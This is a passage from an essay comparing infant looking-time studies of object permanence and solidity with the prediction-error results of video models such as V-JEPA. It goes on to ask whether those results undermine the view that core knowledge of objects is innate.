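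Margoni and colleagues also warn against ranking violations by how much they increase looking time. The same caution makes sense for prediction error, since a large object vanishing may change more of the image than a small one passing through a wall. Higher relative surprise at permanence violations than at solidity violations would not show that the model understands permanence better.

### Four readings of a pass

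A pass on an object permanence test could reflect any of the following:

- Sensitivity to image change: the error rises when neighbouring frames differ in an unusual way.
- Memory of features: the model retains something about how a place looked before a screen hid it, and the error rises if the place looks different afterwards.
- A regularity limited to familiar scenes: the model has learned how a particular kind of scene usually continues.
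- An expectation about objects: the model keeps track of hidden objects in many kinds of scene and uses this information to predict other events.

The table shows which tests a model should pass under each reading, assuming that the videos are properly matched.

| What the model has | Change behind a screen | Same ending, but one object had left | Both tests in unfamiliar scenes | Hidden object blocks another in an unfamiliar scene |
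|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to image change | No | No | No | No |
| Memory of features | Yes | No | No | No |
| Regularity in familiar scenes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Expectation about objects | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The distinction between memory and object permanence comes from a 1998 proposal by Meltzoff and Moore. As Bogartz and colleagues describe it, a baby who remembers a box in a certain place can notice that the place is now empty. This requires remembering the box, but not believing that it existed while it was hidden.

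The toy train test can show whether a model keeps track of the train or only compares the stage before and after. Tracking should produce higher error only if the train stopped behind the screen, whereas comparing will produce the same mismatch whether the train stopped there or rolled away.

Infants passed a related test in an experiment described by Margoni and colleagues. Six-month-olds looked longer when a box disappeared from behind one of two neighbouring screens, but only if they had not learned that the box could move by itself. A memory of how the scene looked would not explain why the box's ability to move mattered.

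V-JEPA-H got fewer than 1% of the hidden permanence pairs in IntPhys wrong, so its results show more than sensitivity to image change. They also show some transfer to unfamiliar scenes, because the model learned from filmed activities and was tested on plain computer graphics. But V-JEPA scored close to chance on the longer occlusions and busier scenes of *IntPhys 2*. A short-lived memory of features that works across different styles of video would explain these results about as well as an expectation about objects. Testing the model with objects that leave the scene in physically possible ways would help to decide between the two explanations.

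The hidden-obstacle test measures whether the model uses its memory of a hidden object to predict how another object will move. If a block stands behind a screen and a ball rolls towards it, the model should predict that the ball will stop or bounce back. The scenes must be unfamiliar, because even PhyDNet, which has no object codes, did well on similar events in *X-VoE* after training on scenes of the same kind. V-JEPA-L showed no clear gain over untrained networks on solidity, so there is little evidence that its memory of one object guides its predictions about another.

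Infants do not pass every version of these tests either. In experiments by Hespos and Baillargeon, infants of four and a half months noticed when a tall object disappeared behind a short screen, but infants did not notice when it disappeared inside a short container until seven and a half months. Margoni and colleagues describe an account in which infants know the general principle but at first leave important details, such as height, out of their representation of an event.

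If missing details can explain why an infant fails a test, they can also explain why a model does. A failure is stronger evidence that the model doesn't grasp the principle when it has the necessary information and doesn't use it. V-JEPA 2 failed in this way when a ball was in a closed box. A probe could detect the ball, but the predictor largely didn't use that information.

### Does V-JEPA's success count against innate knowledge?

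According to the core knowledge hypothesis, humans have innate or early-developing systems for representing objects, numbers and other basic features of the world. Garrido and colleagues conclude that V-JEPA's success challenges the idea that such knowledge has to be built in. They also make the narrower claim that deep learning systems can understand intuitive physics without having this knowledge built in.

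Their case is strongest against an argument Spelke used to defend innate continuity, that experience provides too little evidence to learn from. One successful learner disproves the claim that no system could learn such a regularity from visual experience. V-JEPA had no object slots, yet it scored well above chance on IntPhys after training on only 128 hours of unique video. A baby who is awake for nine hours a day gets that much visual experience in about two weeks.

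However, even if a system can learn a regularity from some data, infants may not learn it that way. Evolution could make an expectation innate even if it could also be learned, because an animal born with it would not have to spend time learning it.

V-JEPA's training also differed greatly from an infant's experience. Counting repeats, it processed about 30 years of video, nearly 400 times the roughly 700 hours that a baby has been awake by the age of two and a half months. Adults had also chosen what to film in the tutorials it was trained on. Su and colleagues used video from children's cameras, but their model's chance-level score on *IntPhys 2* is weak evidence about infants, since other models did hardly better.

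Defenders of innate knowledge can also point out that infants seem to know something V-JEPA has not learned. Infants of two and a half months looked longer when a ball appeared beyond a barrier, whereas V-JEPA showed no clear gain on solidity after much more training. Spelke treats continuity and solidity as parts of one principle, so V-JEPA's results are evidence of learning only part of it. Stahl and Feigenson add that researchers can sometimes observe core knowledge in newborns, who have had almost no time to learn from watching objects.

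The best counterargument is that much of this evidence depends on disputed looking times. Bremner and colleagues found that four-month-olds did not look longer at a solidity violation. If the early results reflect perceptual preferences, infants could have about eight or nine months to learn that objects persist before they begin to search for hidden ones.

But Garrido and colleagues credit V-JEPA with understanding based on the same kind of test used with infants. Anyone who explains the infants' responses by perceptual preferences should require equally strict controls before accepting that a higher response to impossible events shows that V-JEPA understands object permanence.

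Passing such a test would not prove that infants' knowledge is innate. Margoni and colleagues separate the method from the question of where an expectation comes from, and describe evidence that experience can change what infants notice. Infants usually detect a ball changing colour behind a narrow screen at about eleven and a half months, but ten-and-a-half-month-olds succeeded after handling the balls. This fits the view that infants learn everything about objects, but also the view that they start with a general principle and learn which details matter.

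A more relevant experiment would train models on the amount and kind of video that infants see in their first few months, without repeating it thousands of times. It would then test the models on object permanence and solidity using the events from infant studies. Success would make it much more plausible that infants learn these principles. Failure would be harder to interpret, because a different model might learn more from the same video.

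Experiments with animals could test innateness more directly, since researchers can control what a newly hatched chick sees. If a chick that had never seen one object hide another still expected a hidden object to persist, it could not have learned this from seeing objects disappear and return. That would be strong evidence that the expectation is innate in chicks, even if V-JEPA can learn it from video.
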